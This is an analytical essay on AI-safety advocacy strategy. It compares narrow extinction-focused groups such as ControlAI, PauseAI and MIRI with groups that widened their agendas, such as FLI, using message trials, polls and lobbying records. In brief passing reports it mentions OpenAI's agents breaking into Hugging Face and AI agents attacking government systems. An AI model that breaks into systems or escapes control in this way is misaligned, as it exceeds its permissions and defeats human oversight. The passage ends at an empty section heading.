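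Widening under pressure from staff or donors is riskier, because the original problem is still there and the new issue may appeal more to people inside the organization than to those it needs to persuade. A surge in donations makes it easy to give in to that pressure. If supporters give an extra $10 million because they fear for the environment, a group can hire people for a new program without cutting an old one, but it will have to cut something when the surge ends. The Sierra Club's expansion during Trump's first term fits this pattern, though it is unclear from the evidence how much of it came from staff or donors rather than from the leaders' own convictions. Donors can also push for focus, as the Haas Fund and Gill did on marriage.

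Blackford defends the Sierra Club's agenda mostly as a way to gain allies. This can work only if the allies help with the original issue. The club could check whether unions and immigrant groups send people to hearings on coal plants, and whether they did so before the club took up their causes.

Freedom to Marry gained unlikely allies by asking them to support only same-sex marriage. Five of the 25 people who gave it more than $100,000 were Republicans, and together they gave almost $5 million. The hedge fund manager Paul Singer, a Republican whose son is gay, helped recruit other Wall Street donors to the campaign in New York. Many of these donors would probably have refused to support an organization that also campaigned for stronger unions or higher taxes.

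## Experiments on which AI harms move people to act

Like Freedom to Marry, a group that works only on catastrophic AI risk can change its arguments without changing its demand. But if no argument about catastrophe gets many people to act, the group may have to take up more immediate harms to recruit the public. Researchers have recently begun to test how people respond to different AI harms. Most of their experiments compare messages, so they provide only indirect evidence about which issues an organization should work on.

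### The British trial

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the Lab then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the results as index scores. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

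The size of these differences is hard to judge because the post does not explain how the Lab built the index, what any control group read, or how far apart the raw results were. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the Lab probably scaled the other scores to it. If zero represents a control group in which 30% of people were willing to act, and 33% were willing after reading about environmental harms, then extinction's score of 14 would mean about 30.4%. The best and worst messages would differ by less than three percentage points, which a campaigner could reasonably ignore. But if zero means that nobody was willing to act, and 50% were willing after reading about the environment, extinction's score would mean only 7%, and a campaigner could not reasonably ignore a gap of 43 points.

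The trial also has too few participants to reliably detect small differences between groups. The Lab planned eight conditions in each country, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. If it kept to that plan and divided participants evenly, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of people signing a petition, a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

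More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence that people will act than a stated intention. But this figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest, or how many would have signed without reading anything.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But people who already wanted to do something about AI may have been angrier, so making an audience angry may not bring in supporters. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research in which outrage helped petitions spread but did not bring them more signatures.

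Some evidence supports the high score for environmental harms. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. The LessWrong post also cites more than 800 American community groups that oppose data centers. It compares a small-town petition against a data center, which gathered over 1,800 signatures, with the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, which drew about 300 people. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition is much easier than attending a protest. People who live beside a proposed data center also have a large personal stake and a realistic chance of stopping it, which is close to the situation in which Olson expected people to organize.

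### American message tests

Extinction also came last in an American test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 people about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

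This method only ranks messages against each other. One message has to lose in every question, so some would score badly even if all 18 were persuasive. The method also relies on people knowing what would move them, and they may not. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, a researcher describes asking people what kind of climate message would motivate them. They said a gentle and polite one, but in a test on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told them what to do worked better.

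The American test did not include environmental messages, so it cannot show whether they would have beaten messages about job loss. Its focus groups may explain why job loss scored well below environmental harms in Britain. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The results for messages about weapons of mass destruction are more encouraging for groups that work only on catastrophe. These messages had modest appeal, ahead of those about inequality and mental health, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk can talk about engineered plagues without expanding its agenda. The low score for messages about extinction might therefore be a reason to change its leaflets before adding other issues.

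Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because thoughts of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and an AI takeover is far from anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

The last of these obstacles may be shrinking. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) uses the break-in as an example of an emerging problem. The British and American tests both took place before the break-in, so they cannot show whether an actual escape makes people take the larger danger more seriously.

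FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that two definitions of AI made people more aware that it detects patterns and less focused on the idea that it is sentient. Definitions like these could help a group separate its warnings from science fiction, but the experiment measured understanding rather than willingness to act.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

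In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi tested the criticism that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Across three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones to begin with.

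This finding weakens one argument for widening a group's focus, since a narrow group can apparently warn about extinction without making people care less about deepfakes. The experiments do not rule out that such warnings distract legislators, who have less time for other bills when they work on one. They also measured concern, which can rise without anyone joining a group or writing to a legislator.

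Concern seems to be a poor guide to action. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. In the British trial, willingness to act was 20 points higher for job loss than for relationship harms. The two studies used different questions in different places, but a group that relied on the survey alone might choose an issue that is less likely to move people to act.

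### Has fear of losing control fallen?

The LessWrong post also says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic surveyed people only in June 2025, so the 67% would have to come from an earlier survey, and the post does not say which one or how its question was worded. If concern did fall that much, groups that talk about catastrophe would be losing their audience.

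Other accounts of Seismic's work do not support the claim. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite its survey and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was steady at around 60%. The 67% figure in Seismic Foundation's press release is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI.

Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, found that 31% were extremely concerned about losing human oversight, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. A pollster could report that as 85%, 58% or 31%, depending on which answers count as concern. Comparing a broad count from one year with a narrow count from a later year would make concern appear to fall sharply even if opinions had not changed.

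General unease about AI has grown in the meantime. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a smaller rise in the share of people in Britain who saw more risks than benefits, from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. None of these questions is about loss of control, so that fear could have fallen while others grew. But the claim that it nearly halved is too poorly supported to guide a group's strategy.

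### Signatures and committed members

A message that does badly with the average person can still recruit enough people to sustain an organization. Suppose a group reaches 10 million people. A message about jobs persuades 5% of them (500,000 people) to sign a petition, and one in a thousand signers becomes a regular volunteer, so the group gains 500 volunteers. A message about extinction persuades only 2% (200,000 people) to sign, but one in a hundred signers becomes a regular volunteer, so the group gains 2,000. The experiments would rank the jobs message higher because they end after the signature.

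These numbers are invented, and the signers who feel most strongly might equally be parents worried about chatbots. But the possible audience for warnings about extinction is not tiny. Wilson cites a survey in which 22% of people thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In a country of 200 million adults, that would be 44 million people, and if one in a thousand of them became active, a group would have 44,000 members. The same survey found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI risks, so many people who find extinction plausible may be hard to recruit.

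The Lab warned in its proposal on Manifund that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilize people in the real world. An organization also has to keep its recruits for years, during which they will hear from its opponents and perhaps tire of warnings. None of the experiments tested whether recruits would stay that long or whether they would influence lawmakers. The public's reaction may matter less for groups that try to persuade lawmakers directly, as ControlAI has done in Britain with a message about catastrophe.

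### Do recruits move from one AI issue to another?

A group founded on catastrophic risk would benefit much more from adding nearer harms to its agenda if the people it recruited that way then supported rules on catastrophic risk. No experiment appears to have tested whether they do. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favor recruiting people through nearer harms, say that the effect is "not automatic" and depends on campaigners deliberately connecting the two issues.

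The Engagious test comes closest. Its message starts with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face break-in and catastrophe, and ends with six policies. These include government testing of AI systems, a switch to turn them off in a crisis and more local control over data centers. But if support for government testing rises after the whole message, nobody can tell whether the opening about children helped or whether the part about catastrophe would have worked alone.

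An earlier round of the same research found that people supported six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds up, a recruit who joined out of concern about chatbots might back safety tests for powerful models without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Still, agreeing with a policy in a survey is much easier than campaigning for it.

Laws prompted by one harm might also be extended to others, even if the recruits' views stay the same. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a campaign about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which could be extended to catastrophic risks. They also warn that it could stop at age limits for chatbots. The LessWrong post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful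 content on Instagram, contributed to a law that covers far more than that kind of content. But the other harms it covers are also online, and the same regulator could handle them, whereas testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes different expertise. The post calls the overlap with rules for the most powerful models its least proven claim.

Some recruits may want changes that would not reduce catastrophic risk. Residents who oppose a data center because of its noise and water use might be satisfied if the company built it in another county, where it could train the same models. Others may disagree with the group's original purpose. One reader who replied to the post considered extinction risk massively overblown and refused to join a movement focused solely on it, but would join one about the visible harms of AI. A wider agenda could attract this person,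 who might then argue inside the organization for dropping extinction risk.

An organization could test this on its own members. It could randomly choose half of the people who joined because of chatbots and also send them material about catastrophic risk. After a year, it could compare how many in each half had contacted a legislator about safety tests for the most powerful models, and how many had left the organization.

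## AI risk groups that kept or returned to a narrow agenda

ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies mainly in Britain, campaigned against deepfakes before deciding to talk to lawmakers only about human extinction. The protest group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have stayed focused on catastrophic AI risk. ControlAI is the most useful of the three to study because it changed issues but kept lobbying many of the same people.

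### From deepfakes to extinction

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists two earlier campaigns from autumn 2023, both about the most powerful AI systems. One opposed an international endorsement of "responsible scaling policies", in which companies set their own conditions for building larger models. The other opposed exempting large general-purpose models from the European Union's AI Act. In December 2023 ControlAI took up deepfakes and asked for laws that would hold everyone in the supply chain liable, including the companies that build the technology.

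The deepfake campaign gained the support of 64 UK legislators and a motion in the Scottish Parliament. ControlAI also says it led a coalition against deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says the institute launched this coalition in February 2024 with support from ControlAI and groups representing actors and women. That April, the UK government announced a crackdown on creating deepfakes. Others had wanted this too, so ControlAI's share of the credit is unclear.

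Later in 2024 ControlAI began briefing lawmakers on the risk that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, would cause human extinction. It has variously dated the start to September, November and December. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, denies that this was a new concern and, in replies to critics, points to an article in *Time* and other public warnings from 2023. But the agenda did become narrower. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that "we solely focus on extinction risk from ASI" and that they do not raise awareness of other AI risks.

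According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 UK parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence by May 5, 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees, about three of whom briefed UK politicians. Nearly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterward. This rate is impressive, but politicians who agree to meet are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation.

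Switching to extinction did not clearly speed up recruitment. If the deepfake campaign reached 64 supporters by September 2024, it had gained about seven a month. The extinction campaign gained about six a month from September 2024 to May 2026, or seven if it began in December 2024. But deepfakes were already in the news and had obvious victims, while few politicians had heard of superintelligence. The similar rates therefore suggest that talk of extinction puts off lawmakers less than a campaigner might expect from trials with the public.

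ControlAI did not start entirely from scratch either, although lgonza, whose group collaborates with ControlAI, says it began with no parliamentary contacts. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on deepfakes include Lord Browne of Ladyton, who later endorsed the superintelligence campaign, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened a Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026. The earlier campaign on a nearer harm may have helped the later one.

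### What a signature has led to

In the statement they sign, UK lawmakers mention extinction and say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. They do not ask for a ban on anything, so signing commits them to much less than ControlAI wants.

Most signatories seem to have done little in public beyond signing. In April 2026, Miotti and colleagues counted 21 public declarations about extinction or preventing superintelligence by UK lawmakers they had briefed. There were about 110 UK signatories at the time, so at most a fifth had made such a declaration.

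A few signatories have done much more. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban the development of superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If all of these lawmakers were among the 93 Westminster signatories, about three-quarters of that group had moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban.

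The government refused to back the ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. At the Labour Party conference in late September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On November 19 another signatory, Ben Lake, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber.

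By the standards of Andrews and Edwards, ControlAI has helped put its issue on the agenda and gained access to many legislators, but has not yet won a policy. lgonza compares it with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for its size. That conclusion depends partly on counting peers, who made up about half of its Westminster signatories. It recruited roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months, though it had sympathetic newspapers and a popular cause.

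The Big Ask is a harder case for advocates of single-issue organizations, because Friends of the Earth, which ran it, works on many environmental issues. The group launched the campaign in 2005 to demand a binding climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill after 18 months, and it became law in 2008. Like Greenpeace in the Brent Spar dispute, Friends of the Earth made one clear demand without giving up its other work. It also had at least 120 staff, and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem.

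### Growing by adding countries

ControlAI has expanded into new countries instead of new issues. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) reports that a single employee in Canada has briefed over 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and that more than 40 parliamentarians there publicly support the campaign. ControlAI's work also led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

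Miotti and colleagues want a budget of $50 million a year, which they think would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban. With $500 million, they put the chance at about 30%. These estimates imply that each of the first 50 million dollars raises the chance, on average, about 4.5 times as much as each later dollar. Falling returns were a reason to spread a budget out in the earlier examples, and ControlAI plans to spread its budget across countries. But the estimates are weak evidence for any plan because, as a critic points out in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, they come mostly from "gut feeling", according to a footnote.

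### The case for focus

Miotti and colleagues argue that vague worries about AI produce weak policies. They expect politicians to look for half-measures, because a ban would require countries to give up economic and military advantages. They think only a clear understanding that human survival is at stake can overcome this pressure. The argument is strongest if nothing short of a ban would work. Someone who thinks safety tests or liability would greatly reduce the risk has more reason to welcome supporters who care mainly about chatbots.

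They also argue for honesty. Many experts worry about extinction in private but talk about milder risks in public, which makes their concern look insincere to politicians. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a post by a ControlAI employee, says the first staffers and MPs to see the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and over 100 parliamentarians signed. The employee advises against changing the message to please a party, because lawmakers will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the group.

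Some critics doubt ControlAI's honesty, and one accused its leaders of deception and of strategically conflating existential risk with other matters. Miotti replies that ControlAI does not hide its concern about extinction, which appears on its homepage and in the statement lawmakers sign. His reply is persuasive about the current campaign, but a lawmaker who signs a call for regulation might still be surprised to be asked for a ban.

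The third argument is that focus makes it easier to appeal to every party. The employee found that a lawmaker's party made little difference to the meetings, and the supporters come from across British politics. Miotti says ControlAI avoids "omnicause anti-technologism" partly because it does not want to help build a coalition against technology in general. A reader of Transformer, an AI news site, warns that tying AI safety to a list of left-wing causes would alienate the American right, which the movement needs while Republicans are in power. The NRA lost support on the left by aligning itself with the right.

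Miotti and colleagues claim that extinction risk involves little conflict between interest groups, since almost nobody wants to die. But AI companies have a great deal to lose from a ban, while everyone else would share the benefit. Olson expected the smaller group to organize better in this situation. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 through 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ControlAI mostly approaches legislators, but it suggests that a conflict already exists.

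### PauseAI and MIRI

PauseAI, founded in 2023, asks governments to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems until they can be made safe. According to another Transformer reader, the group rejects the label "anti-AI". This lets it oppose the most powerful systems without opposing AI as a whole, but it may make the group less attractive to people who dislike AI for other reasons.

PauseAI relies on volunteers and protests, so the size of its public following matters more to it than to ControlAI. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. The organizers considered this a major step forward, but a crowd that size would not put pressure on many MPs. The turnout doesn't show that a wider agenda would have worked better. PauseAI was less than three years old, and a march about several AI harms might have drawn just as few people.

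MIRI has changed its methods while keeping its focus on the danger of advanced AI. It spent most of its history on technical research into making such AI safe. In 2024 it gave priority to policy and public communication because it had concluded that the research was unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states their view.

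The institute has also worked out what a halt would involve. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. It argues that governments should take the danger seriously even if the chance of extinction is only 10%.

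MIRI's head, Malo Bourgon, testified at the Canadian hearings and was still publicly discussing an international agreement in May 2026. MIRI and ControlAI complement each other much as Levitsky's specialists did in Chicago. MIRI supplies detailed arguments and a treaty, and ControlAI finds legislators to hear them. Miotti and colleagues praise the book but note that nobody can publish one every week, whereas an organization can hire more people to hold briefings.

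All three groups have a narrow agenda but a very large demand. Steedly and Foley found that protest groups that tried to displace their opponents usually failed. A ban on superintelligence would still let AI companies sell many other products, but it would end a project on which some have staked their future. Dropping deepfakes from the agenda did not make this demand easier to accept.

### Access without voters

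ControlAI has a larger public following than you would expect from PauseAI's protests, but it is spread thinly. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. That is an average of about 77 people in each of the 650 constituencies, and few of them are likely to choose an MP on this issue alone. UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten signatures.

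A group can also lose its supporters in Parliament quickly. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but only 49 remained after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less exposed to a single party's defeat because its supporters come from several parties. About half of its Westminster signatories are peers, who can't lose their seats in an election but also have no electoral reason to keep pressing the issue.

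ControlAI replies that public support will grow once more people have heard the message. It thinks people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. With $50 million a year, it would aim for about 2 billion advertising views, enough to show one message ten times each to 200 million people. But people can remember a message without voting on it, and a candidate can safely ignore a concern that millions of people share if it doesn't affect how they vote.

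A narrow message may also limit who stays. In an anonymous comment, one Transformer reader complains that newcomers to AI safety organizations feel ostracized if they don't share the belief in doom. This is weak evidence, but groups could check the claim by asking departing volunteers why they left.

### Focus or events?

News about AI could explain some of ControlAI's success. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate that Lord Fairfax opened quotes a question based on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control. Breese attributes the pressure for legislation in autumn 2026 to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and to reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. Davies (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced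 AI* that Lake mentioned similar incidents before the Commons debate.

ControlAI had 125 signatories and an amendment before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so neither that incident nor later ones can explain them. The count was still "over 125" when Sobel wrote about the bill that autumn, which suggests that alarming news alone did not bring in many more signatures. The briefings probably produced much of the early support, though AI was also improving quickly and getting more coverage throughout that period.

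The ban bill, the letter and the Commons debate all came after the break-in, and it is much harder to say whether they would have happened without it. ControlAI already had a draft bill, written with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, and an MP who had proposed an amendment, so it was at least ready to act, much as the Anti-Saloon League was ready to exploit the First World War. A multi-issue organization could have prepared in the same way, but only if it had kept staff on superintelligence while other AI issues were getting more attention.

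## AI risk groups that widened their agendas

ControlAI stopped campaigning on deepfakes in 2024, but its partner in that campaign, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), kept adding issues. FLI, a nonprofit known for its 2023 letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems, has since campaigned on jobs, children and family life. The Alliance for Secure AI, founded in 2025, now keeps a public count of jobs lost to AI. FLI and the Alliance both still warn about the dangers of advanced AI.

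### The case for widening

The main argument for widening is that people who worry about extinction are too few to outweigh the AI industry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement needs ordinary people with more immediate worries. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew at most a couple hundred people, even though the city is famous for protesting. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. He expects that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that whoever has organized by then will shape them.

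McCoy also thinks that the people AI has already hurt will fight hardest. Olson might doubt that large personal stakes are enough, because graduates who can't find work are numerous and scattered.

In a comment on Transformer, a reader of the essay objected that unemployment is a problem of AI governance, not AI safety. The reader considered layoffs a separate problem from losing control of AI, which means that a system acts against the people overseeing it. The reader also saw no reason to give unemployed people more of a voice in preventing extinction, since it would affect everyone.

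Job loss and catastrophic risk mostly need different laws. Retraining programs might help people who lose their jobs, but they would not make any AI system safer. Still, a safety group could have good reasons to work on a problem that isn't about safety, as temperance groups did when they supported women's suffrage. A safety group that campaigns on jobs is betting that people who join because of layoffs will later support rules on catastrophic risk.

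In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht gives reasons to expect the bet to fail. He argues that a popular movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and that people with those worries could end up setting its direction. Safety advocates would find it hard to steer the movement back. The most useful safety policies change as the technology changes, but members who joined to support one demand may see a new one as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can point to traffic deaths to explain a move from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety advocates have no similar measure to point to, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

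Signs of this problem appeared in spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building data centers until Congress had made AI safe, shared out its economic gains and stopped it from raising utility prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The article calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, but says that joining the coalition may be the only way to get those concerns considered. The bill had almost no chance of passing, so it is better evidence of the coalition's priorities than of what would survive in an enacted law.

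Leicht would like to see many separate organizations campaign on nearer harms, each speaking for one group of people, such as artists or workers. His proposal fits Olzak and Ryo's finding that variety among civil rights organizations helped their movement. It also implies that catastrophic risk groups should leave nearer harms to others.

### The Future of Life Institute's new issues

FLI was already a multi-issue organization before it took up deepfakes. Since 2014, it has worked on extreme risks from technology, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI. Its 2023 letter gathered more than 33,000 signatures, according to Longterm Wiki.

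The 2024 deepfake campaign departed from this agenda, since a fake pornographic video can ruin someone's life but does not endanger humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists the youth-led group Encode among the campaign's partners. According to the report, the campaign also played "an instrumental role" in supporting other legislation, including SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk.

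If that is true, it is a rare example of a campaign on a nearer harm helping one on catastrophic risk. But the report doesn't identify which supporters moved from one campaign to the other. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, so it would presumably have supported the bill even without the deepfake campaign.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) widened its agenda much further in 2026. In January it held a meeting in New Orleans, and the meeting's preamble, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), warned of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, caregivers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. This lets FLI present chatbots, layoffs and superintelligence as one issue. Whether they are one issue depends on the laws FLI asks for, because a law against replacing caregivers with chatbots would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

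In February FLI announced Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign that could cost up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, says the campaign aims to reach the millions of Americans who already feel AI's effects and whose views are missing from the election debate. The narrator of one ad quoted by The National (2026) asks whether the next generation will grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and says machines cannot raise children. The quoted passages don't mention extinction.

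In March FLI announced a statement of shared principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its measures include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Criminal liability might make executives more careful about every kind of risk, but labels would do little to stop a system that had escaped human control.

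The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also helps religious groups voice their own hopes and concerns about AI. It says that most people in the world belong to a traditional religion, but that religious views are largely absent from strategic discussions about AI. This work brings FLI new allies and perhaps new arguments, but it doesn't necessarily add an issue to its agenda.

FLI still works on catastrophic risk. It grades AI companies on safety and has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In May 2026 it finished an 18-month project with the Federation of American Scientists (2026) on how AI affects global risks, including biological and cyber threats.

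It is hard to say what share of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) work this represents. In late 2026 its home page listed four recent projects: the safety grades, the ads, the declaration, and a one-day assembly in Washington based on the declaration. Only the safety grades were clearly about catastrophic risk. But the page where Hardin (2026) announced the declaration, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, still showed an earlier version of the menu, which listed a proposal for a global AI agreement instead of the assembly. That one change halved the share of projects clearly about catastrophic risk, from two in four to one in four, so counting projects is a poor way to measure FLI's focus.

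### What FLI gained

The Future of Life Institute's spending nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, based on its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2023 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Spending | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organizations | $9.9 million | $26.7 million |
| FLI's own programs | $5.4 million | $17.6 million |
| Management | $1.0 million | $1.9 million |
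| Total | $16.3 million | $46.2 million |

There is little reason to credit this growth to the wider agenda. FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, so its budget barely grew in the year it took up deepfakes. In 2025 FLI did no fundraising, and a single donor provided 99% of its revenue. The donor was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has FLI's executive director on its board. FLI's income is therefore almost no evidence of whether a wider agenda appeals to donors in general.

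Unlike the Sierra Club, FLI can take up a new issue without worrying that thousands of members will stop paying their dues. But it depends on one foundation's support, and its net assets at the end of 2025 would have covered only about five weeks of spending at that year's rate.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has gained allies. The organizations that endorsed the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* counted more than 40 endorsing organizations. FLI says over 650 people attended the assembly. ControlAI and PauseAI also endorsed the declaration, without widening their own agendas. But the unions and family groups might not have signed a declaration only about extinction.

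FLI's work on nearer harms has also given it access to a Republican state government. In March 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. FLI also says it helped shape the European Union's AI Act, but most of that work came before it took on the newer issues.

FLI has taken on new issues, but Dawn reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House still describe its work as "doomerism".

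Widening seems to have brought FLI allies and access, and its advertising now focuses less on catastrophic risk. Nobody knows whether widening has made laws on catastrophic risk more likely. A list of FLI's grants by subject would show how much of its money still goes to catastrophic risk. FLI could also survey people in the five states where the ads began and in similar states without them. If the ads made people more worried about chatbots but no more supportive of safety tests for powerful models, they would have done little for FLI's original purpose.

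### The Alliance for Secure AI

The Alliance for Secure AI started in Washington in June 2025 to educate the public about the risks of advanced AI. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organizer of the conservative Tea Party movement and has run campaigns for Republican members of Congress. According to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*, the group spent a six-figure sum in its first month on ads with different messages for different political audiences. It has since criticized Meta and OpenAI for failing to protect children, and in March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts jobs lost to AI.

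It isn't clear that the Alliance widened its agenda. The Petition Site's *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now* summarizes an open letter, apparently from the summer of 2025, in which the Alliance already warned about the automation of white-collar jobs. The job tracker may have changed the group's emphasis more than its range of issues. The ads aren't evidence of widening either, because they varied the group's arguments but not necessarily its demands. People may compare the messages and trust the group less, as a ControlAI employee warned that lawmakers might.

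By April 2026 the tracker had counted more than 127,000 lost jobs. It includes jobs for which someone cited AI as a contributing factor, so some might have disappeared anyway. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for layoffs that have more embarrassing causes. That month Steinhauser (2026) wrote that AI could destroy an estimated 300 million jobs around the world. The tracker's total was about 0.04% of that, so a skeptical reader might think the warning was exaggerated.

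A running total of job losses gives reporters something new to write about, and it is the kind of visible measure that Leicht says AI safety lacks. But it is the wrong measure for a group that cares mainly about catastrophe, because job losses could fall even as AI systems became more dangerous.

The effect of the Alliance's work on jobs is therefore unknown. The most useful data would be its income, staff, press coverage and meetings with legislators before and after March 2026. It would also help to know how often stories about the tracker mentioned any danger besides unemployment.

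### Encode and California's safety laws

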